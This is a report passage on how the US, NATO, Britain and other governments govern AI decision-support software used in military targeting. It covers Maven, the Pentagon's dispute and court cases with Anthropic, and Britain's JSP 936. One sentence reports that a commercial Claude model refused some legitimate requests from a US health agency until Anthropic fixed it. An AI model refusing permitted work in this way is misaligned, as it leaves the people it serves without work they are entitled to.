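Neither ally is stricter overall. The shared system would apply both A's rule on pictures and B's rule on civilians, so it would hold back two of the three strikes, while each ally alone would have held back only one.

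NATO has traditionally handled such differences through national caveats, restrictions a member puts on how a NATO commander may use its forces. During the 2011 campaign in Libya, for example, Dutch F-16s helped enforce the no-fly zone but did not bomb ground targets. NATO air headquarters have also had national representatives, known as red-card holders, who can refuse a mission for their own country's aircraft.

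Caveats have nearly the opposite effect to Oktenli's proposal. If Ally B won't strike the barn, the commander can send Ally A's aircraft, and if Ally A won't strike the quarry, the commander can send Ally B's. NATO then strikes all three sites without delay, each under the more permissive ally's rule. Every country has respected its own limits and the commander has kept the operation moving, which helps explain why caveats have survived decades of complaints from commanders.

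Caveats work less well for data. In 2011 Germany stayed out of the Libya campaign and withdrew its crew members from NATO's jointly owned AWACS radar planes. But if Ally B's drone took the picture of the barn, a caveat on Ally B's pilots does not stop Ally A from using it for a strike that Ally B would not have approved. Ally B might discover its part in the strike only afterwards. It could also face a legal problem, because international law can hold a state responsible for knowingly helping another to commit a wrongful act.

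Applying every member's limits to every strike would be too restrictive. If each of 32 members rejected 5 per cent of proposed targets, and their objections were unrelated, only 0.95³², or about 19 per cent, would satisfy them all. In practice, many members would object to the same targets, so the share would be higher. With only three countries involved, at least 85 per cent would pass. A workable rule might therefore apply only the limits of the countries that supply the weapon, the decisive data or the officer who approves the strike.

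Deciding whose data were decisive requires good lineage. If Maven has merged Ally B's picture with two radar tracks and an intercepted call, somebody must be able to tell whether the barn would still be on the list without the picture. The rule could also discourage sharing, because Ally A might wait for its own drone to avoid Ally B's veto. Waiting would cause a delay, but it would give Ally A a second look at the barn.

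Software can easily enforce a limit on the age of a picture or the rank of the approving officer, but not proportionality, which is a legal judgement. Even a numerical limit depends on the accuracy of the estimate it is applied to. Ally B's rule on civilian deaths would not protect the people in the hypothetical food warehouse, because the software had estimated that none would die.

Governments may also be reluctant to declare their limits. An enemy who learned that one ally never strikes within 200 metres of a clinic could place launchers within that distance. A government may also prefer vague rules so that it can decide each case on its merits or avoid an argument in parliament. The shared system could keep a rule hidden by answering only "permitted" or "ask the national representative", but anyone who sent it enough test cases could work out much of the rule.

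Kunertova recommends that NATO develop a shared understanding of escalation thresholds, decide in advance what should trigger a response, and delegate authority for situations that leave little time. She aims to avoid both escalation and paralysis, so she gives more weight to speed than Oktenli does. Allies could combine the two recommendations by letting a headquarters act at once against a launcher that is about to fire, while keeping the strictest limits for fixed buildings, where delay does less harm.

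According to NATO's account of the Ankara summit, members announced more than $40 billion in spending on defences against drones and measures to help new suppliers expand production. The account lists no agreement on which country's limits would apply to a shared strike. Members could begin by including the barn example in the next Steadfast Deterrence exercise, with one country supplying the picture and another the aircraft, and recording how long the two staffs take to discover that their rules differ.

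## What does the United States require of its own forces and suppliers?

Apart from the law of war, most of the rules on how American forces may use Maven are Pentagon policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite without a vote in Congress. The broadest are five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO adopted a nearly identical list of six 20 months later, adding lawfulness and replacing "equitable" with bias mitigation. The American principle on traceability is more specific about data than NATO's, since it requires sources that staff can audit. The Pentagon's principles apply to all of its AI, including software that only gives advice. They set no thresholds, and the Pentagon's AI office must turn them into testable requirements.

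### Does Directive 3000.09 cover software that only recommends?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets much more detailed rules for weapons. It replaced a 2012 version. Designers must allow for the "appropriate levels of human judgment" discussed earlier, a phrase that neither version explains, as the Arms Control Association noted. Testing must be realistic and continue after software changes. Screens must be easy for trained operators to understand. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before forces receive them, though the deputy secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need.

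The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The definition includes weapons whose software finds possible targets, points them out to the operator or ranks them, which is much of what Maven does. The directive can therefore cover a function in a weapon system but not the same function in another system. The examples below are invented.

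| System | Covered? | Senior approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that searches an area and picks its own target | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | Yes |
| A ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | No, under an exception for defending crewed ships and bases |
| An armed drone whose software marks trucks for the pilot to choose from | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
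| An unarmed drone with the same software | No | No |
| Headquarters software that ranks buildings for attack | Probably not | No |

The last row includes "probably" because the directive leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to a separate military dictionary. The more natural reading is that the directive doesn't cover Maven, and the House committee that wants to extend it to mission planning seems to agree. But somebody could argue that software that matches a bomb to a building and passes the plan to an aircraft has become part of the weapon.

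Bringing Maven under these rules would have a limited effect. It would not need senior approval, because a person still selects each target. But the rules on testing and screens would apply, so the Pentagon would have had to retest Maven after replacing its language models in 2026. Such tests might well miss a problem like the one at Minab, where the software could have worked as designed but used an outdated record. The requirement that staff be able to audit data sources would have been more useful there, but only if someone had audited them before the strike.

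### A strategy built around speed

On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the war in Iran, Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, to become an "AI-first" force. He gave the order in the department's AI strategy (2026), one of three memoranda that together set what the law firm Holland & Knight's guide for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), calls a wartime-speed agenda.

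The strategy starts with seven projects, each with one accountable leader who must show progress every month. Agent Network, the project closest to targeting, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". GenAI.mil is meant to give three million soldiers and civilian staff access to leading commercial models at every level of classification. The other projects cover new ways of fighting, simulation, turning technical intelligence into weapons, deterrence and office work.

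Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", which in AI usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. He listed testing and certification among the areas in which the department must remove "blockers", along with data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring. A new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Read literally, this power could extend to the five ethical principles and to much of Directive 3000.09, although under the directive only the deputy secretary can waive its senior review.

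Hegseth still wants testing, through continuous field experiments with feedback from operators within days. Operators can readily report that a tool is slow or confusing, but they are poorly placed to discover that a building on a target list is now a school, because an operator at headquarters never sees who was inside.

The strategy also calls for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Whether this deadline is reckless depends on preparation. Testers need about 2,300 cases with known answers for each model to tell with reasonable confidence that the error rate has risen from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. A computer can run these cases quickly, but collecting them takes far longer. An office that had built the set in advance could reuse it for each release. Users would still need time to learn where the new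 model fails.

Hegseth gave every part of the department 30 days to hand over its catalogues of data and systems. Any office that refuses a request from the AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. These rules address one of the failures behind Minab, where the analyst's note about the school was stored in a tool that was not linked to the target database. But the memo sets no comparable deadline for checking whether the data are correct, and easier access also lets old records spread further.

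The AI office must report how quickly projects deploy, how often people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Use and mission effect will largely determine future funding. The listed measures do not include errors or civilian harm, unless "mission impact" is meant to cover them. A project could therefore score well with a tool that is quickly deployed and widely used but unreliable.

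The strategy's section on "responsible AI" bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and requires the department to use models free from suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses. Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by 8 July 2026). Defense One (2026) reads the strategy as treating responsible AI and ethics as blockers. That goes a little beyond the text, which neither repeals nor mentions the five principles. But Hegseth also told the AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo, so officials know that he prefers speed when it conflicts with the principles.

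### Maven becomes permanent

Defense One reports that on 9 March 2026, nine days after the Minab strike, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg set out in a letter how Maven would become a "program of record". This status gives a programme a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. Feinberg set 8 April as the date for moving Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to the Pentagon's AI office.

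It makes sense for the AI office to be responsible for software that now does much more than analyse pictures, but the January strategy measures that office by speed of deployment. A permanent programme could receive more scrutiny, because Congress can question its budget each year, but it is harder to cancel if the tests go badly.

### How the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" led to a public break with Anthropic, whose model Claude was then part of Maven. The fullest account of the dispute is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company. The two sides agreed on most of the facts but interpreted them differently.

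American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither prohibition ruled out decision support, such as helping officers prepare strikes that a person then approved, so that use was never in dispute.

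In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created with saboteurs in mind, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

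The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The bombing of Iran began the following morning, when Maven still included Claude.

The Pentagon was therefore relying in combat on a supplier that it had just declared a danger. A practical explanation is that replacing a language model in a classified system takes time, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to do it. Palantir's technology chief said in October that the model had been replaced.

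### Who should set the limits?

The government's main argument is that the president and Congress, whom voters elect, should decide what the armed forces may do, rather than an unelected software company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to gain "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". If every supplier set its own restrictions, an officer with a lawful order would first have to find out whose model each tool was using.

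There is also an operational argument that no commander under missile attack should have to call a supplier for an exception. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time if they needed one. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues for the America First Policy Institute that a company is free to criticise the government and refuse its business, but that a supplier that missions depend on creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

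Anthropic bases its argument on what its product can do. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He said the company's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not questioning the department's operational expertise. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. He also confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about.

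On this view, the restrictions are terms of sale. They no more give Anthropic command of the military than refusing to certify an engine for a certain aircraft gives its manufacturer command of the air force. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its terms, because it could not see what military users typed, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

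The strength of the government's argument depends on how much the law covers. If, as CNN reported, the law sets few explicit limits on AI in targeting, then "any lawful use" leaves most of the limits to Pentagon policy, which in practice is set by one appointed secretary rather than by elected officials. He still has a better democratic claim to set them than a company's board does. Anthropic's position has a similar weakness, because a company can relax its own rules whenever it likes, and Anthropic had just offered to drop most of its rules.

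A lawful use may also be an unreliable one. It may be lawful to ask a language model to estimate how many people are in a building, but foolish to rely on the answer. The Pentagon's principle on reliability calls for "explicit, well-defined uses", which the phrase "any lawful use" does not specify. However, the clause governs only what a supplier may forbid, so the Pentagon can still restrict a model to tasks on which it has passed tests. That safeguard depends heavily on the testing that the January strategy aims to speed up.

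### Two courts and two statutes

Both sides accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. They went to court over the supply chain label, which Hegseth had applied under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation before Lin in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend it while the case continued (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The appeals court gave its final ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the reasoning in detail.

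| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | A provision that Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military systems | A broader supply chain security law of 2018 |
| Central test | Whether an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Whether "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
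| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes, in effect | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The rulings conflict only partly, because they apply different statutes. The judges in Washington said they did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The courts disagree mainly about the government's motive.

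Lin had strong evidence on that point. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, and the claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation weakened once the company showed that it lacked the access to do so. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here". By April, according to press reports cited in her order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

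Lin also saw a contradiction in Hegseth's threats, since the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. This argument is less convincing, because a force that depends more on a product has more to lose if the supplier changes it. The email is harder to explain, although a signed promise might have reassured Michael about the company's intentions.

The majority in Washington relied on a different risk, which does not require a back door. The Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic's training shapes how each one behaves. There is a small precedent from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. However, the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new model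 before approving it, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The same risk applies to whichever company replaces Anthropic.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concerned that the next company would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat itself. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The ruling does not stop a supplier from telling the Pentagon how often its model mistakes a school for a barracks. But a supplier that has watched this dispute may be slower to write such a warning into a contract as a limit on use, and officers are less likely to hear about a warning that appears only in a manual.

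For now, the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin's order blocks the wider ban on Anthropic's dealings with other agencies and contractors. In court, the government described the other designation as much narrower than Hegseth had online. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers said it would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a military security system.

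Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority used a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's own words point to a narrower threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, and the full court could rehear the case and still reach the same result.

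### What Congress has put into law

To exclude a supplier under the law at issue in California, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress. Lin found nothing in the record showing which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered.

The two measures described earlier on human control of AI in targeting were still proposals when Air & Space Forces Magazine and Axios reported them. The House committee's plan to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning would bring Maven's planning functions under at least some of the directive's rules. If Congress only told the Pentagon to apply the directive, a later secretary could weaken it and still obey the law. If Congress instead wrote the requirements for testing, auditable data and clear screens into the statute, only Congress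 could remove them, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them.

The bill requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source would also narrow the standard contract clause that allows "any lawful use" of a model. A strike on an AI-generated target without that check would no longer be lawful, so the clause would not cover it, whichever company supplied the model. Elected authorities would then be setting the limit, as Hegseth has demanded, and it would bind the Pentagon more firmly than a supplier's terms of service can.

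## How do other governments' positions differ?

The American directive on autonomous weapons probably leaves out headquarters software such as Maven, but Britain's closest equivalent explicitly covers such software. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), is a directive on the AI the ministry develops and uses. Its examples include decision support tools that develop courses of action, allocate tasks or plan logistics.

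Almost every government says that people remain responsible for military AI and that the law of war applies. Their differences are easier to see by comparing what each government requires of the data, who must answer for the result, what the person has to do, and how compliance is checked.

### Britain's "must" and "should"

JSP 936 applies five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, which are close to NATO's six: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does, so the directive doesn't list permitted and forbidden systems. The directive uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that staff apply as far as they can. The table sorts the instructions that matter most for software that advises on targets.

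| | Compulsory ("must") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Record the provenance of machine learning data; keep training, test and verification data separate; control versions of all data that influence the output | Show that training data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate |
| Who answers | State who is responsible in each agreed context of use | Appoint an ethics manager and independent assurance for large or risky projects |
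| Human role | State where people are involved, and re-examine this when the use changes | Identify other sources of information besides the AI's advice; have an expert check the output behind risky decisions |
| Checking | Monitor performance; withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds | Give whoever owns the risk of a decision details of how the AI was built and tested |

Most of the measures that might have helped at Minab are in the right-hand column. An officer who looked for a source other than the software could have found the school, as could an expert who checked the site. British staff may skip either step if they have a reason. Timeliness is also missing from the four qualities that training data should have.

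The rule on version control is compulsory, and on a plain reading it covers a target database, because the entries influence what the software proposes. But version control only records which entry the software used and when somebody changed it, so it would have kept the false Minab entry without showing that it was false.

JSP 936 is more specific about trust than most policies. It describes training as critical for users to calibrate their trust in a system under different conditions, and says the training should include unusual cases that force them to return to older ways of working. The directive also warns that errors in advisory software may be subtler than those in robots, because a believable but wrong answer can mislead the person who reads it.

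Even the compulsory rules allow some flexibility. The cover note calls the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state" and instructs teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. Alignment is only recommended for AI already in use. The ministry also promised to review the directive at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

### How Britain rates the risk

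Staff must give each use of AI one of five ethical risk ratings, based on how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. A service or agency can itself approve uses rated minor or moderate. Uses rated major go to a defence-wide committee. Those rated severe or critical go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, and in exceptional cases to ministers.

The level of approval should depend on the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, assuming that they work as intended. That assumption is weak for decision support, where the main safeguard is usually a person. Suppose a tool proposes 1,000 sites, 20 of which are civilian. If the team assumes that reviewers will catch 19 of the 20, one error remains and the project may look moderate-risk. If hurried reviewers catch only four, 16 errors remain and the same tool should need a minister's approval.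 The team could measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting some in an exercise before it asks for approval.

Under the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, staff must refer uses of AI in "kinetic effects" (physical force), as well as novel and contentious uses, to the ministry's AI policy unit if the risk is high enough. JSP 936 doesn't define "kinetic effects", so a team could argue that software that only ranks buildings has no such effects.

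The rule on withdrawal is stricter. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. American forces kept using Maven for weeks after the Minab strike. A British commander who did the same would have had to justify it, but could have answered that the software had behaved normally and the record was wrong.

### Seventeen responsible officers

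The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) requires each of its main organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. *Laying the Groundwork* (MOD, 2025) names 17 organisations that have one, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. These officers ensure that their organisations have suitable procedures and training. Each year, every organisation sends the Second Permanent Under-Secretary a statement of ethical assurance, which must be backed by auditable evidence.

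The officers are responsible for procedures, not strikes. According to MOD, they do not develop, test or certify systems, and they are not directly responsible for using them in operations. In May 2024 the ministry's ethics panel heard that every defence organisation was nominating an "AI Ethics Senior Accountable Officer" (MOD, 2024). By November the title no longer included "Ethics" or "Accountable". The change may have been routine, but the new title describes the job more accurately.

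In the invented case of the clinic listed as a radio station, a British responsible officer would have to explain why nobody had tested the software for changes in a building's use. The commander would still have to explain the strike, but the officer's role is useful because the purchasing office and the team that installed the software had each done roughly what their rules required. One senior person would answer for the gap between their responsibilities.

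The ministry describes the work as being at "a formative stage". Somewhat more than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics by October 2025. In some, technical experts supported the responsible officer on top of their ordinary jobs. The ministry also reported that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity, but it based this on the organisations' own statements.

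CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that the duty to monitor AI in service has not yet been turned into specific contract terms, so a supplier may have no obligation to help when a model gets worse. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying the directive's requirements. The toolkit for rating ethical risk is in Part 2 of JSP 936, which is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for teams that build AI for the ministry. The public can therefore read the names of the five risk levels but not the method for choosing between them.

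### The Digital Targeting Web

The Digital Targeting Web, a new British system, will be a hard test of these rules. It is meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the armed forces. POST (2026), Parliament's science and technology office, describes it as decision support for human operators. The government announced £1 billion for it in 2025, and planned a basic version for 2026 and delivery in 2027. Sir Richard Barrons, a retired general who helped write the 2025 defence review, told MPs that the web would rank targets and allocate them to weapons, with AI managing the data "supervised by clever people" (quoted in Drone Wars, *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, 2026).

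POST gives two hypothetical examples of how the web could work. In one, a ship detects drones flying towards a British base. In the other, a radar picks up a suspected enemy tank, and a reconnaissance drone confirms it before the system finds the best weapon nearby. Both involve objects that are clearly military if the sensors are right, unlike a building whose record is out of date.

The web also depends on a shared digital foundation that is behind schedule, and on old systems that weren't designed to exchange data. If one of these systems holds a warning that the others can't read, Britain could repeat the failure that kept an American analyst's note about a school out of the target database.

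Under JSP 936, a responsible officer must be satisfied that AI or data from abroad complies with British policy before British forces use it. That would be hard for one officer to do for a system like NATO's Maven, because it would require the supplier's test results and some knowledge of 31 other countries' data. The requirement is weaker when Britain shares its own AI with others. The officer "should" then be satisfied, as far as possible, about how they will use it.

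### Who checked the policy paper?

A freedom of information request revealed in November 2026 that the UK Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information in its paperwork, according to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026).

This may not break any rule. JSP 936 excludes common office tools if the material they produce carries little risk, and makes users responsible for checking the output. Where the directive applies, any document or image made with AI must say so. The directive itself includes such a note, which says that an "AI/Human partnership" helped to produce the cover page and foreword and that humans wrote the rest.

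Without central tracking, however, the ministry cannot easily tell how many documents lack such a note but should have one. Mistakes in policy papers can affect military decisions even though the papers don't select targets. For example, an AI summary might omit a caveat about a tool's error rate. If nobody checks it and a policy paper relies on the summary to set the number of reviewers at every headquarters, the omission could affect thousands of decisions.

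### The argument about secrecy

British campaigners say that outsiders can't judge whether the safeguards work. Overton (2026) argues in *Britain's military AI revolution* that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. Drone Wars has listed 26 military AI programmes and says the Ministry of Defence refused to give any details of three of them, the Royal Air Force's Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon.

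Drone Wars also objects to two recent changes. Ministers gave a £100 million taskforce for rapid AI development "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". These exemptions are similar in approach to the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, though it is unclear whether they cover JSP 936. The ministry has also replaced its AI ethics panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group". The old panel had met ten times by October 2025, included critics of the ministry and published at least some of its minutes. If the new group does the same, the change of name will matter less than the campaigners fear.

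JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) policy on AI, says that defence must be seen to be ethical as well as behave ethically, and it requires "as much transparency as possible" within security limits. MOD presents its report on the responsible officers as part of that commitment. Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed* reports that officials refused to name the AI program helping to analyse submissions to the defence review, saying that disclosure "would likely prejudice current and future strategy development and operational capability".

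That refusal is defensible, because somebody who knew the program could word a submission to exploit its weaknesses. But that reason does not cover everything critics want to know. An enemy would learn very little from the number of systems at each risk level or the number that staff had withdrawn.

Airwars asked for the ministry's assessment of the only civilian death that Britain accepts causing in ten years of bombing Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. A tribunal ruled for the ministry but criticised the lack of any published procedure for dealing with civilian harm, according to Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’*. This matters for AI because a force that rarely finds civilian deaths will have few errors to trace back to its software.

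### Japan: command, responsibility and a choice of suppliers

Japan's defence ministry published its Defence AI Vision on 27 November 2026. The document revises an earlier AI policy, which said that "human involvement must be ensured". The new text says that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", according to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026).

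The change in wording matters because someone in command gives the orders and answers for them, while a person who is merely involved may have no authority. But the new wording is clearer about who is responsible than about how much that person must know. An officer can still bear full responsibility for a decision after looking at it for ten seconds.

The vision has five fundamental principles for using AI, including keeping human judgement in decisions and not blindly accepting AI recommendations. Few governments address automation bias so directly in a policy of this rank. The principle against blind acceptance is still hard to enforce unless officers record their own view before they see the software's recommendation.

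The vision also requires AI research, development and use to comply with the law of war and Japanese law. The Japanese government expects AI to turn information such as radar data and satellite images into decisions and actions quickly, and to help with cyber defence and supply. The public account gives no rule for choosing between speed and careful judgement.

Japan wants to avoid "excessive dependence" on particular technologies, products or suppliers, and to keep the ability to choose and continuously improve its own AI systems. It also intends to manage critical data itself. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is a good reason to avoid depending on one supplier, since a military that had built everything on Anthropic's model would have had six months to replace it.

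Independence has drawbacks, though. Japan wants its AI to work alongside that of its allies, and the United States, its main ally, uses Maven. Buying the same product would be the easiest way to be compatible with American forces. If Japan uses three suppliers instead, it has to test three sets of models after every update, and its officers have to learn where each one tends to fail.

The vision is stronger on control of data than on their accuracy. Compliance is also less developed than in Britain. The ministry's 2025 guidelines classify AI equipment under development as high or low risk and require legal and technical review of high-risk projects. They apply to research and development, so a planning tool that the ministry buys ready-made may not get the same scrutiny.

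### Four more NATO members

France, Germany, the Netherlands and Canada have all accepted NATO's six principles, so the interesting question is what each has added.

The French defence ministry set out three principles in its 2019 AI strategy: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the permanent responsibility of command. "Sufficient" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate" is in the American directive. France is more distinctive in the defence AI capacity it has built under the ministry's control. Since 2024 a ministry agency called AMIAD has developed and coordinated defence AI, and France has ordered a classified supercomputer so that sensitive data can stay under the ministry's control. This independence is limited, because the supercomputer contract went to Orange and an American company, Hewlett Packard Enterprise. A defence ethics committee advises the minister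 but cannot stop a project.

German law is firmest on responsibility. Under the Soldiers Act, superiors are responsible for their orders and may give only orders that comply with international law. The Act predates today's AI programs by decades, but it still makes an officer responsible for ordering a strike on a program's advice. A 2016 service regulation also sets out how the defence ministry reviews new weapons, means and methods of warfare. By contrast, the 2021 coalition agreement's promise to reject lethal autonomous weapons entirely outside human control was a political commitment, and that government has since left office. Germany has said much more publicly about such weapons than about the data behind a program's recommendations.

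In 2016 the Dutch government accepted advice that people should exercise meaningful control in a "wider loop", which includes setting the objective, choosing the target and the weapon, and estimating the harm to civilians. This is a more useful view of where control belongs, because someone who only approves the final strike is too late to influence most of these steps. The idea came from a debate about autonomous weapons, but it suits decision support even better because software now helps with these steps.

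Human control throughout the process can still fail if officers can't check the information an ally gives them. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. Dutch officers had taken part in the decision, but they had little means of checking what they were told about the people living nearby. An independent commission concluded in January 2025 that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on its American partners' intelligence. AI was not to blame, but a Dutch officer who reads an ally's data in Maven could be in the same position.

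Canada's 2024 defence AI strategy was unusually frank in saying that the department and the armed forces were not yet positioned to take advantage of AI and that their efforts were fragmented. It aims for them to use AI throughout the organisation by 2030, and makes ethics, safety and trust one of five lines of work. The strategy is a plan and is not binding, unlike British rules that use the word "must".

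Canada's 2019 directive on automated decisions is binding on civilian departments. It requires officials to assess a system's impact, publish the result and keep a human decision-maker for the most serious cases. The directive left out national security systems, so someone applying for a benefit had a clearer right to a human decision than someone living near a possible target. The sound reasons for not publishing a targeting tool's details don't explain why the armed forces could not make the same assessment in secret.

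### China's policy and its officers' doubts

In a 2021 position paper on military AI, the Chinese government said that humans must always bear ultimate responsibility, that weapon systems should remain under human control, and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. It also called for AI data to be kept secure and its military use limited. The paper relies on states to restrain themselves and includes no way to check whether they do.

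Much of this could appear in a European document. The power to suspend a system is a real requirement, but it suits weapons better than systems that give advice, because an officer who switches off a program that ranks buildings still has the rankings it already produced.

Chinese specialists have been more candid about the difficulties. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on military AI published between 2017 and 2022. He reported in 2024 that the writers worried about collecting and managing military data, vulnerable networks and sensors, and whether commanders could trust systems they did not understand. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own. A model trained on exercises may learn how Chinese officers imagine an enemy will behave rather than how an enemy actually behaves.

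These writers do not speak for the government, and some may have been arguing for bigger budgets. Still, their doubts are much the same as those of NATO's handbook writers. These doubts are also evidence against the claim that China will hand decisions to machines while Western forces hesitate, because officers who distrust the software may be slow to use it, whatever their leaders announce.

### Russia, India and Israel

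Russia accepts that people should control weapons that use AI, but argued in a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that each state should decide the form of that control. A Russian commander could comply with this policy by approving each strike or by setting general limits in advance. Russia considers existing international law sufficient, and its public position contains little about data quality. Its defence ministry created a department for AI in 2022, but no outside body can check how Russian forces use AI in Ukraine.

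In October 2024, General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, launched a framework that gives developers and evaluators criteria for judging whether AI in the armed forces is trustworthy. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. None of them is about human control or command responsibility, which almost every other government puts first.

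This apparent omission may reflect the framework's purpose, which is to guide software testing. India's chain of command exists independently of it. Unlike NATO's planned certification standard, the framework assesses the product itself, so it could reveal a faulty tool but would do less about an officer who never reads the test results.

Israel has more documented combat experience with software that proposes targets than any other country in this group, but has published very little about its rules. The army's main public statement on Lavender and the Gospel is that analysts must examine each target independently. At the talks on autonomous weapons, Israel has favoured "appropriate" human judgement, as the United States does. After a disputed strike, a military fact-finding body can examine the strike and pass its findings to the army's chief lawyer. Israeli soldiers may well have detailed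 and binding orders on AI, but outsiders cannot compare those orders with the practices that officers described to reporters.

### Which differences matter

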